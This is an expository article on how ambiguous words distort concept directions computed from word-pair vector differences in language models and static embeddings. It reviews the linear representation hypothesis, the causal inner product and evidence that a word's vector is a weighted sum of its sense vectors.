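# How ambiguous words distort concept directions computed from word pairs

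## Word senses, token vectors and concept directions

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of a few hundred to several thousand numbers. Researchers who study how a model handles a concept such as gender or grammatical number often look for a direction in the vector space that represents the concept. They commonly take pairs of words that differ, ideally, only in that concept, subtract one word's vector from the other's in each pair ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man"), and average the differences. The average is an estimate of the *concept direction*.

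The recipe grew out of a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lay close to the vector for "queen". The general claim behind it, that models represent concepts as directions, is now called the *linear representation hypothesis*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also note that the early evidence was uneven. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the puzzles in one analogy test ("a is to b as c is to what?") but under 30% in a larger one.

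The subtraction treats each word as though it had one meaning. "Queen" can also mean a chess piece, a playing card or a bee, and a single vector for the word represents all these meanings. The difference between "queen" and "king" may therefore contain information unrelated to gender. How much it contains, and whether separating the meanings first would remove it, depends on the kind of word and the kind of vector.

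### Ambiguous words

A *sense* is one conventional meaning of a word form, and a word form with more than one sense is an *ambiguous word*. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) lists four senses of "bank": the financial institution, the edge of a river, a long seat, and the sideways tilt of an aircraft.

Linguists classify ambiguous words by whether their senses are related. In *homonymy*, unrelated senses share a form by accident, as with "skate" the fish and "skate" the verb for gliding on ice. In *polysemy*, the senses are related, as with the mouth of an animal and the mouth of a river. Polysemy is much more common, and according to *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), most words are polysemous to some degree. Removing a short list of words like "bank" is therefore not enough to get clean word pairs.

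A word can also be ambiguous in its part of speech. "Works" is a verb in "she works late" and a plural noun in "the works of Bach". Many linguists would call these two different words with the same spelling, and would hesitate to call this polysemy. A model that takes plain text as input receives the same string of letters in both cases. The same is true of "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb, but not of "sea" and "see", which sound alike but are spelled differently.

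### Tokens and four kinds of vector

A language model processes text as tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these units, which come from a fixed vocabulary and can be whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Each token has a number that identifies it but does not indicate its meaning. In Svozil's example, token 7193 is no closer in meaning to token 7194 than to token 20. The tokenizer usually keeps common short words whole and splits longer or rarer words into pieces.

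Splitting words into tokens adds a kind of ambiguity that dictionaries don't list. *Conceptizer* (2026), which trains models with a loss on concepts, groups the tokens of a vocabulary by the concepts they can express. It assigns the token "care" to 45 concepts, 12 of which come only from longer words that begin with the same token, such as "careening" and "carefree".

Word2vec and GloVe, the standard tools of the 2010s, give each word a *static embedding*, one fixed vector learned from the words that surround it across the whole training text. All the senses of "bank" therefore share one vector, as *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (2021) points out.

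Suppose someone marked each use of "tie" in the training text as the article of clothing, the drawn match or the physical act, then trained a new vector for each marked form while leaving all other words as they were. These new vectors would be the *sense vectors* of "tie". Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) describe this thought experiment in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* and argue that the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of its sense vectors.

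They describe the senses as lying in "linear superposition" within the word's vector. In research on neural networks, "superposition" now usually has the meaning used in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which is that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than its space has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. A 300-dimensional vector that adds up two senses of "tie" is a superposition in the older meaning but is not evidence of the newer one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly discusses the sum of senses among concepts related to feature superposition.

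A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also begins with one fixed vector per token. Each layer then computes a new vector at every position in the text, using information from the positions before it. The vector for one occurrence of a token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. "Bank" starts from the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank" but can end up with quite different hidden states.

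To predict the next token, the model computes the inner product of its final vector for the text so far, the *context vector*, with the *unembedding vector* of every token in the vocabulary. Each inner product is that token's *logit*, its raw score as the next token. Like static embeddings, unembedding vectors stay fixed once training ends. "Bank" has one unembedding vector, which has to produce a high logit both when the text so far is about a mortgage and when it is about a canoe. Some models, including Google's Gemma, use a single table for both the starting vectors and the unembedding vectors.

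The names vary from paper to paper. Many authors call the context vector an "embedding", although it belongs to a whole text and changes with every added token.

### Directions from counterfactual pairs

The definitions on which much of the later work draws come from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They write λ(x) for the context vector of a text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

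P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

That is, it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum over the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. The divisor is the same for all tokens and drops out when one compares two of them:

log [ P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x) ] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

So for every text, the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors determines how much more probable the model makes one token than the other. If the right-hand side is 1, "queen" is about 2.7 times as probable as "king", and if it is −1, the ratio is reversed.

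Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor in the output that can change on its own. Formally, it is a hidden variable W that depends on the text so far and helps determine the next word. They consider only concepts with two ordered values, so male⇒female has W = 0 for male and W = 1 for female. A *counterfactual pair* is two outputs, Y(0) and Y(1), that differ only in the value of W. Both ("king", "queen") and its French counterpart ("roi", "reine") are such pairs.

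The concept has a direction, written γ̄_W, if for every counterfactual pair the difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. The step from "king" to "queen" may be longer or shorter than the step from "roi" to "reine", but both must point in exactly the same direction. The formula for the log odds then implies that the log odds of the female word over the male one equal λ(x)·γ̄_W times a positive constant that depends on the pair, whether the next word should be in English or French.

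Real vectors meet the demand only roughly. Park and colleagues therefore estimate the direction by the mean difference over n pairs,

γ̃_W = (1/n) Σᵢ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))],

and then scale it to unit length. Averaging helps to the extent that each pair errs in its own way. An error common to many pairs stays in the mean.

Word pairs can avoid a problem with the *linear probe*, a classifier trained on context vectors to predict the concept. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, a probe could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness. The difference between "roi" and "reine" avoids this error because both words are French. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that their direction might count as an ideal probe. Their argument is sound as long as the two words in each pair differ in only one respect.

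### Separable concepts and the causal inner product

Two concepts are *causally separable* if a word exists for every combination of their values, so that either can vary freely while the other stays put. Gender and language pass the test:

| | male | female |
|---|---|---|
| English | "king" | "queen" |
| French | "roi" | "reine" |

Moving along a row changes the gender and keeps the language, while moving down a column changes the language and keeps the gender. English⇒French and English⇒Russian fail the test because no word can be both French and Russian.

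Whether two concept directions are perpendicular depends on the inner product, and training does not single one out. The seemingly natural requirement that separable concepts have perpendicular directions therefore depends on which inner product we choose. If we multiply all unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix A and all context vectors by the inverse transpose of A, every logit and prediction stays the same, but the angles between the unembedding vectors can change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a cosine, the usual measure of whether two differences agree, requires an inner product, although computing a mean difference does not.

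Park and colleagues define a *causal inner product* as one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. The direction from "king" to "queen" then has inner product zero with the direction from "king" to "roi". To find such a product without listing every concept, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uninformative about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French hardly helps anybody guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products and work with the simplest member,

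⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Under this product a step counts as long if it goes in a direction in which the vocabulary varies little, and as short if the vocabulary varies a lot there. Park and colleagues say plainly that they have no principle for choosing this member over the others.

Park and colleagues also use the inner product to compute vectors that steer the model. For each concept, they define a second direction, for context vectors, from pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding this direction to a context vector should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". Text pairs that change one concept without changing any separable concept are hard to find, so they compute the direction by multiplying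 the word-pair direction, γ̄_W, by Cov(γ)⁻¹. Anything in γ̄_W that is unrelated to the concept therefore also goes into the steering vector.

Lee and colleagues caution that an inner product near zero is weak evidence that the geometry has captured meaning. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions, and rescaling by the covariance can make random vectors nearly perpendicular without any causal separability. They also caution that the theory applies only to the last layer, where the model takes inner products of context vectors and unembedding vectors, so it may not hold for hidden states in earlier layers.

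### When the word does not settle the concept

Park and colleagues assume, in a single sentence, that the output word determines the value of a concept with certainty. For example, if the model outputs "king", then W = 0. Their whole construction rests on this assumption, which lets them specify a concept by listing its word pairs. The assumption is tolerable for "king" but fails for "right".

Take the concept left⇒right, with ("left", "right") as a counterfactual pair. "Right" is also the opposite of "wrong" and a legal entitlement. If a model prints "right" after "At the lights, turn", then W = 1. If it prints "right" after "Yes, your answer is", W has no value, because nothing in the sentence is on either side of anything. The token and its unembedding vector are the same in both cases, and somebody who sees only the token cannot tell which case it was. ("Left" is no cleaner, being also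 the past tense of "leave".)

This ambiguity also causes a problem for the definition of a direction. We can add a second pair, ("leftward", "rightward"), and assume for simplicity that each of these words is one token. The definition requires the differences within the two pairs to be parallel, so in every text the log odds of "right" over "left" must be the same positive multiple of the log odds of "rightward" over "leftward". After the text "Yes, your answer is", a competent model will give "right" a much higher probability than "left", with log odds of, say, 6. Nothing in the text favors "rightward" over "leftward", so those log odds should be near 0, and no fixed multiple that fits ordinary texts about directions will turn a number near 0 into 6. Under the strict definition, the concept therefore has no direction. λ(x)·(γ("right") − γ("left")) still gives the exact log odds of the two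 tokens, but it no longer measures whether the text is about the right-hand side.

Averaging over twenty or thirty pairs may well remove the stray meaning of "right", since few other words for sides and directions also mean "correct". It is less likely to remove the unintended sense of "works". Park and colleagues test one concept that turns verbs into their third-person form ("accept", "accepts") and another that turns nouns into plurals ("album", "albums"). The pair ("work", "works") would fit either list, as would ("play", "plays"), ("walk", "walks") and many others. Because the unintended sense is of the same kind in all these pairs, the mean would keep it.

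Even "king" is somewhat ambiguous. Park and colleagues test it on texts that include one about a lion and one about a deck of cards, and they report noise from tokens that also serve as pieces of longer words.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) keep this assumption in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a newer paper from the same group. They sort the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs and neutral tokens. For male⇒female, "father" and "mother" form a pair and "friend" is neutral. The probability of "mother" is the probability of the female value times the probability of the shared meaning, "parent", and an ideal change of gender moves probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". They acknowledge that probabilities may not always factor in this way. The sorting gives each token a single place, but "right" would need at least two. If "right" counts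 as neutral, left⇒right loses its most common word. If it is paired with "left", an ideal shift towards "left" would turn "Yes, your answer is right" into "Yes, your answer is left".

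## Evidence that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its senses

How much harm an unintended sense does to a word pair depends on how much of that sense the word's vector contains. For static embeddings, the best-known answer is the weighted sum of sense vectors that Arora and colleagues propose:

v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3 + …

The *Linearity Assertion* states that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, with no negative weights α. This is surprising because word2vec and GloVe never add up sense vectors. Their training minimizes a nonlinear function of how often words occur near each other, in text that does not mark senses.

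Several experiments support the claim that a word's vector is close to *some* weighted sum of its sense vectors. People often describe the result as a frequency-weighted sum, but it is much less certain that each weight equals the sense's share of the word's uses. Arora and colleagues started out with different weights.

### A random walk through topics

Arora and colleagues start from a simplified model of how text comes about. At each point in a text the writer is talking about something, which the model represents by a vector c, the *discourse vector*. It does roughly the job of a topic. The model draws c from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. It then draws a window of n words, independently of one another, with probabilities

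Pr[w | c] = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c

where v_w is the vector of the word w, and Z_c is the sum of such exponentials over the whole vocabulary. A word is likely when its vector points in about the same direction as c. Language models use the same softmax formula for the next token, with the context vector in the place of the topic. In the older model on which this one builds, c drifts slowly as the text goes on, hence the name "random walk".

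The mathematics becomes manageable if we also assume that Z_c ≈ Z exp(‖c‖²) for some constant Z, so that Z_c depends on the length of c but not on its direction. This is plausible if the word vectors are spread fairly evenly over all directions.

Suppose we see some words and want to guess the topic. Bayes' rule gives the mean of c once we have seen a single word w,

E[c | w] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w,

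and once we have seen a whole window,

E[c | w₁, …, wₙ] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v_w₁ + … + v_wₙ),

where I is the identity matrix. If we take all the windows that contain w and average the guesses we make from them, we must get the guess that we would make from w alone. Setting the two equal and solving for v_w gives Theorem 1:

v_w ≈ A u_w, with A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹.

Here u_w is the word's average context. To compute it, we take the mean of the word vectors in each window that contains w, then average these means.

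The same matrix A turns any word's average context into that word's vector. In practice, A mostly shrinks the directions of very common words such as "with", "as" and "the", which appear near almost every word. To illustrate this, Arora and colleagues sorted 1,000 windows containing "access" into five clusters. The words nearest to the center of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they applied A to the center, the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

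Under the model, word2vec and GloVe vectors are a fixed linear map of v_w, so the theorem also applies to them.

### From average contexts to weights

Theorem 2 concerns a word w with two senses, s₁ and s₂, which occur f₁ and f₂ times in the training text. Averaging over all windows that contain w is the same as averaging over the windows of each sense and then mixing the two averages in proportion to their numbers:

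u_w = [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] u_s₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] u_s₂.

Because A is linear, applying it to both sides keeps the proportions:

v_w ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)] v_s₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)] v_s₂.

If 900 out of 1,000 uses of "tie" are about clothing and 100 are about drawn matches, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The same argument works for any number of senses.

The argument relies on the topic model only for Theorem 1. Any method whose word vectors are a fixed linear function of average contexts must produce these weights, whether or not it assumes discourse vectors.

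There is a catch, though. The proof applies Theorem 1 to the ambiguous word and also to each of its senses, and the model cannot hold exactly for all of them. If both senses follow it, then

Pr[w | c] = [exp(c·v_s₁) + exp(c·v_s₂)] / Z_c,

and a sum of two exponentials is not the exponential of any single inner product c·v_w. So there is no vector with which the ambiguous word would follow the model too.

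The same problem appears in vector lengths. In the model, more frequent words tend to have longer vectors. If an ambiguous word has two equally frequent senses, it is twice as frequent as either one, so its vector should be longer than theirs. But if the senses' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, half of each added together gives a vector about 30% shorter than either. Theorem 2 therefore describes a vector that correctly summarizes the word's average context, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given training method produces that vector.

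### The earlier, logarithmic weights

Theorem 2 in this form belongs to the version that Arora and colleagues published in 2018. Their first account of the work, from 2016, has a different formula. They had merged two random words into one artificial word, trained a vector for it, and found that it lay very close to the plane spanned by the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. The more frequent word had a weight of about 1. The rarer word's weight was about 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r, where r is the ratio of the two frequencies. A word nine times rarer than its partner thus kept a weight of 0.52, and under Theorem 2 it would get 0.1. (The formula breaks down at a ratio of about 100, where the weight reaches zero.)

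To explain this, Arora and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, a standard measure of how strongly two words attract each other:

PMI(w, x) = log [ P(w, x) / (P(w) P(x)) ].

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words w and x is zero if they occur near each other exactly as often as expected by chance, and 5 if they do so about 148 times as often (using natural logarithms throughout). The inner product of two word vectors is assumed to equal the PMI of the words. Suppose a word is merged with a partner r times as frequent, and a context word x occurs only near the rarer of the two. Then x occurs near the merged word as many times as it did near the rarer word, but the merged word is 1 + r times as frequent, so the PMI falls by log(1 + r). For context words of the more frequent partner, it falls by only log(1 + 1/r). With r = 9, the losses are 2.30 and 0.11.

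The frequencies thus enter by subtraction from a logarithm, and the resulting formula is

v_w ≈ [1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r)] v₁ + [1 − c₂ log(1 + r)] v₂,

where v₁ belongs to the more frequent word and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If all the relevant PMIs were 5, both constants would be 1/5, and the rarer word's weight at r = 9 would be 0.54, which is very near the 0.52 from the experiment.

The derivation makes the simplifying assumptions that the original vectors fit the PMIs perfectly, that no context word occurs near both of the merged words, and that the vectors of a word's context words scatter evenly around the word's own direction. It also requires, roughly, that the frequency ratio be smaller than the number of dimensions. Arora and colleagues concluded that the logarithm gives less frequent senses "superproportionate weight", which they considered a key to their success in recovering senses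 from word vectors.

The 2018 version has a new model, a new proof and no logarithm in Theorem 2. One later passage still refers to "the logarithm in the theorem statement", which seems to be left over from the older text. Readers who cite the paper for frequency-proportional weights are citing its theorem correctly, but the same group had measured a different relationship between weights and frequency.

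### What PMI does to a mixture of senses

For vectors that fit PMI, we can work out the effect of mixing senses without assuming that the senses have separate context words. Let pᵢ be the share of sense sᵢ in the uses of w. The probability of finding x near w is then a plain average over the senses:

P(x | w) = Σᵢ pᵢ P(x | sᵢ).

Dividing both sides by P(x) and taking the logarithm gives

PMI(w, x) = log Σᵢ pᵢ exp PMI(sᵢ, x).

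This is an identity, so it holds without assuming a model of text. It also shows the source of the disagreement with Theorem 2. Both start from the same average over contexts, but PMI then takes a logarithm, which compresses large differences.

If one sense of a word has a 10% share and a PMI of 5 with some context word, and the other sense has a PMI of 0 with it, the word as a whole has a PMI of log(0.1 × 148.4 + 0.9) = 2.76. If PMIs averaged linearly, as the inner products would under Theorem 2, the result would be 0.5. The table compares the fraction of the rarer sense that remains in the word at various shares.

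| Share of the rarer sense | Weight under Theorem 2 | PMI of the whole word (5 for the rarer sense, 0 for the other) | That PMI as a fraction of 5 | Weight by the 2016 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.31 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 3.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 2.76 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The last two columns agree fairly well, considering that one is calculated from a made-up PMI and the other comes from a curve fitted to trained vectors.

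But the fraction depends on the strength of the association. For a sense with a 10% share of the word's uses, the word keeps 71% of a PMI of 8 but only 25% of a PMI of 2. So if a method fitted PMI, a sense would have no single weight, and a weighted sum of sense vectors could only approximate the word's vector.

Trained vectors don't fit PMI perfectly either, because a few hundred dimensions cannot reproduce the PMIs of a whole vocabulary. In the objective that Arora and colleagues analyzed in 2016, each pair of words counts in proportion to how often it occurs. The context words of a rare sense seldom occur near the word, so errors on those pairs add little to the objective. This pushes the weight of a rare sense back down. Word2vec and GloVe are closely related to the PMI methods, so a weight above the sense's share is plausible for them, but the exact amount has to be measured in experiments.

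### Arora and colleagues' tests

One of the three tests in the 2018 paper concerns Theorem 1 and does not involve word senses. Arora and colleagues sampled paragraphs from Wikipedia, took a window of 20 words around each occurrence of each word, and computed the word's average context, with less weight on very common neighbors. They then fitted the matrix A on two thirds of the words and used it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining third. The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without the matrix, the average contexts had a cosine of only about 0.58 with the GloVe vectors.

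Since Theorem 2 follows from Theorem 1, the average cosine of 0.96 is also the best support for proportional weights. It doesn't confirm them, because either set of weights is compatible with that average. The average covers all kinds of words, and for a word with one dominant sense, the two sets give nearly the same vector. Even where the two vectors differ most, their directions are similar. For example, if two sense vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 has a cosine of 0.93 with the sum with weights 1 and 0.52.

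The next test repeats the merging experiment on a larger scale. Arora and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia, picked pairs of words at random, and replaced both words in each pair with a single artificial word, or *pseudoword*. They then trained vectors for the pseudowords while holding the other words' vectors fixed, and compared the results with the weighted sums that Theorem 2 predicts. They ran the test with GloVe and with SN, their own embedding method.

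| Merged pairs | Cosine, GloVe | Relative error, GloVe | Cosine, SN | Relative error, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The great advantage of pseudowords is that we know their "senses" and have a proper vector for each. The cosines are high for 10 pairs and, for GloVe, just as high for 1,000. However, we can't determine from them which weights are right. If the true weights followed the 2016 logarithmic formula, the cosine between the true vector and Theorem 2's prediction would never fall below 0.92 for perpendicular vectors of equal length, whatever the frequency ratio. A measured cosine of 0.91 could therefore come from either set of weights plus some noise. To decide between them, one would have to fit the weights freely for each pseudoword and plot them against the frequency ratio,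 as the group did in 2016.

Pseudowords also model only homonymy, because the two random words combined in each one have little to do with each other. The senses of a polysemous word share many of their context words, so the test cannot show whether the senses of "mouth", as in the mouth of a river and the mouth of an animal, add up in the same way.

The remaining test uses real words. Ideally, it would use real sense vectors, but that would require marking the senses of many words by hand throughout a large text. Arora and colleagues instead approximated the sense vectors using WordNet, a large hand-made dictionary that gives a definition and example sentences for each sense. For each sense, they computed the average vector of this short text and applied the matrix A to it. They then measured the angle between each word's own vector and the *span* of its sense vectors, which is the set of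 all vectors made by adding up multiples of them. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding method.

The cosины between a word's vector and the span of its sense vectors are far above chance, since a handful of random directions in 300 dimensions would give a cosine of about 0.13. But random directions are a weak baseline. A word's definitions contain many words from its usual contexts, and text about the same topic would probably do well without being divided into senses. The span also accounts for only 52% to 58% of the squared length of the word's vector, as given by the squared cosines. The rest might come from senses that WordNet lacks, from the crude sense vectors, or from something that is not a sum of senses.

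Most importantly, a word's vector can be close to the span even if its senses don't have the predicted weights. The vector in the span nearest to the word's vector can have any weights, including negative ones, which the Linearity Assertion rules out. A word whose senses had weights of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of the predicted 0.9 and 0.1 would pass this test equally well.

### When many words are ambiguous at once

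In the merging test with 10 pairs, nearly all the words around a pseudoword are ordinary words with their old vectors, whereas in real text the neighbors of an ambiguous word are mostly ambiguous too. Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2017), in *Geometry of Polysemy*, considered this a serious gap in the 2016 evidence, which rested on a single pseudoword made from two words. They repeated the experiment with word2vec's skip-gram method, which learns to predict a word's neighbors from the word itself. They created between one and several thousand pseudowords at a time, merging two to five words into each. The fit got worse fairly quickly as the number of pseudowords grew, and they called the linear hypothesis "fragile".

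Their explanation is that the 2016 derivation requires context words that occur near only one of the merged words, a condition that nearly holds for a few merged words but plainly fails for thousands. They ran each setting only once, for lack of computing power, but the larger 2018 test is consistent with their results, with cosines of 0.75 and 0.77 for 30,000 pairs.

Overlapping contexts probably don't fully explain the decline. Theorem 2 in its 2018 form does not require separate context words, because averages mix in proportion however much the contexts overlap. The two methods also declined at very different points in the 2018 test. At 1,000 pairs, SN had already dropped to 0.72, while GloVe was still at 0.91. The contexts overlapped equally for both, so the training methods must matter too. For real words, the result for 30,000 pairs is the more realistic guide. It suggests that a weighted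 sum of senses captures somewhat more than half of the squared length of a typical word vector, about as much as in the WordNet test.

Mu and colleagues dispute that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, but they accept that it is closely tied to the word's contexts. They represented each sentence by a three-dimensional subspace that captures much of the variation among its word vectors. The vector for "typhoon", a word with one sense, had an average cosine of 0.69 with the subspaces of the 14,829 Wikipedia contexts that contain it, compared with 0.31 for random contexts. Separate senses also seem to have separate directions. For "crane", the contexts about birds roughly shared one direction and the contexts about machines another, although they show this with only four sentences for each sense.

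### Evidence about the weights

An experiment in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (Wilson and Schakel, 2015) was not about senses, but it checks the weights more directly. Wilson and Schakel trained word2vec's CBOW method, which predicts a word from its neighbors, on 482 million words of Wikipedia. They replaced occurrences of a word with a family of pseudowords and also scattered these pseudowords at random through the text, so that the share of random contexts ranged from 0% to 100% across the pseudowords. We can think of such a pseudoword as having two senses, that of the original word and a meaningless one that appears in any context.

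As the random share grew, the vector moved smoothly from the original word's vector to a short vector roughly perpendicular to it. When the word's frequency was held constant, the vector's length fell about linearly. Theorem 2 predicts this because the meaningless sense contributes almost nothing and the original sense loses weight in proportion to the random share. The PMI identity instead predicts a slow decline that steepens as the random share nears 100%. The meaningless sense has a PMI of 0 with every context word, so with half the contexts random, a PMI of 5 would fall only to 4.31. For CBOW, then, each sense's weight seems to be about proportional to its frequency.

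In the same experiments, when Wilson and Schakel varied a word's frequency but kept its contexts the same, its vector grew longer with frequency. A rare sense may therefore have a shorter vector to begin with. If so, a rare sense with a weight of 0.1 contributes less than a tenth of what the dominant sense would contribute at full weight. Even where the theorem holds, then, a sense's frequency weight does not fully describe its contribution to the word's vector.

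Skip-gram may behave differently. In *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016) generated 100,000 sentences in a toy language with two kinds of context, representing two meanings. Most words occurred in only one kind, but five occurred in both, and the share of one sense ranged from 50% down to 25%. They trained a linear classifier on the unambiguous words to detect whether a word can occur in that sense's contexts, then applied it to the five ambiguous words in 50 trials per setting.

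All methods did well when the senses were equally common. When the rarer sense had a share of 25%, skip-gram was still close to 100% correct, as was CWindow, a relative of CBOW that takes word order into account. CBOW was the least robust of the neural methods. The skip-gram result is hard to explain if each sense is weighted by its share. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of two vectors is the same weighted average of their scores. If the common sense has a share of 75% and scores −1, and the rarer sense scores +1, the word should score −0.5 and the classifier should miss the rarer sense. The rarer sense evidently had more influence than its share. However, all five test words were positive cases, so a classifier that leaned towards "yes" would also have done well.

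The method that uses PMI directly, without a neural network, performed worst. It failed on every test word once the rarer sense had a share of about 35% or less. The toy language explains this result, which seems to contradict the idea that PMI protects rare senses. The language has only two kinds of context, about equally common, so a context word can be at most about twice as frequent near a given word as it is overall, and no PMI is much above log 2, or 0.69. If a sense has a share below one half, the PMI between the ambiguous word and that sense's context words is negative, and this method replaces all negative values with zero. In English, a sense's characteristic context words can be a hundred times as frequent near it as they are overall, so most of the PMI remains at a share of 35%.

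### Rare senses in real words

The largest study of real ambiguous words avoids both pseudowords and dictionary definitions. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, took advantage of the links in Wikipedia. When an editor links "apple" to the article about the fruit or the one about the company, the link marks the sense. They sorted the linked articles into 34 broad classes, such as food, organization and location, and treated each class in which a noun occurs as one of its senses. This gave them a text of 550 million words with marked senses, so they could train real sense vectors and compare three vectors for each word:

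- the ordinary trained vector, which ignores the marks
- the sum of the sense vectors weighted by their shares, as in Theorem 2
- the plain sum of the sense vectors, in which every sense has a weight of 1.

They then trained classifiers to detect a word's classes from its vector, and tested them on 44,250 words, half of them ambiguous. A separate classifier predicted whether a word has one class or several. They also used the vectors in ordinary language tasks, such as identifying what type of thing a name refers to in a given sentence. The classifiers in the upper two rows are small neural networks.

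| Test | Share-weighted sum | Trained vector | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting all classes of a word (F₁ score, 400 dimensions) | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.844 |
| Deciding whether a word is ambiguous (accuracy) | 81.1% | 81.2% | 97.1% |
| Type of a name in its sentence (score out of 100) | 65.4 | 64.6 | 61.6 |

The plain sum does best at finding all of a word's classes, because that requires information about rare senses, and worst at recognizing a name in a sentence, because that mostly requires the dominant sense. For example, "Friday" is nearly always a day but occasionally a mountain, and with the plain sum the classifier took it for a location in a sentence about an announcement by a US attorney's office. The trained vectors score between the two sums on both tests. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that training weights the senses more equally than their shares would, but not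 fully equally.

We would expect this if rare senses had more weight than their frequency implies. But the trained vectors were closer to the share-weighted sum in all three rows, and the two were almost indistinguishable when used to tell whether a word is ambiguous. The extra weight of rare senses therefore looks moderate in this study, and smaller than the 2016 formula suggests.

The comparison is indirect because Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured how well a classifier can find a sense in a vector, and did not estimate the weights. Senses that all have a weight of 1 don't necessarily contribute equally, because their vectors differ in length. The study's 34 classes are also much coarser than dictionary senses, so a noun with two meanings that are both kinds of food counts as having one sense. The study doesn't include verbs.

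They also found that the classifier's detection rate in trained vectors dropped sharply for senses that made up less than about 30% of a word's uses. For share-weighted sums, the drop came at about 40%. Even with plain sums, the classifier found fewer of the rarest senses, which they attributed to causes other than weighting, such as the small number of occurrences from which to learn a rare sense. Detection also depended on the number of senses. For words with more than three classes, the classifier found only 60% to 70% of the classes in the trained vectors.

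Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also conclude that training on more text does not necessarily help with rare senses. On a subset of 13,000 test words, widely used GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words had an overall F₁ score of 0.685, while vectors the researchers trained on their own, much smaller text scored 0.715.

A word's vector can contain a rare sense even when a classifier fails to find it, because a sense with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 can be too faint to detect among the many other differences between words. If most of the words on a list have the same kind of unintended sense, these faint parts point in similar directions and add up, while the differences between individual words tend to cancel.

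## What an ambiguous word does to a difference between two word vectors

Suppose a researcher pairs two words, a and b, because their intended senses differ in one concept. If each word's vector is a weighted sum of sense vectors, then

v_a = α s_a + r_a

v_b = β s_b + r_b,

where s_a and s_b are the vectors of the intended senses, α and β are their weights, and r_a and r_b are the weighted sums of all the other senses the words have.

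The two intended senses have something in common, and we can separate that from the way they differ. Let c be the midpoint of s_a and s_b, and let u be half the difference between them, so that s_a = c + u and s_b = c − u. For "right" and "left", c stands for being a side at all, and u points from left to right. Subtracting one word from the other gives

v_a − v_b = (α + β)u + (α − β)c + (r_a − r_b).

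The researcher wants the term (α + β)u, which points along the concept direction if the intended senses differ only in that concept. Ambiguity can shorten this term but cannot change its direction. The other terms are contamination from shared content that fails to cancel and from the unintended senses of both words.

Subtracting one word vector from another cancels their shared content, c, completely only if α = β. If one word always has its intended sense and the other has it with a weight of one third, two thirds of c stays in the difference, even if the second word's other senses add nothing. This shared content is easy to overlook because people usually explain the success of subtraction by saying that shared content disappears. For example, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) write in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* that "Paris" minus "France" presumably cancels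 what is specific to France and keeps what distinguishes a capital city.

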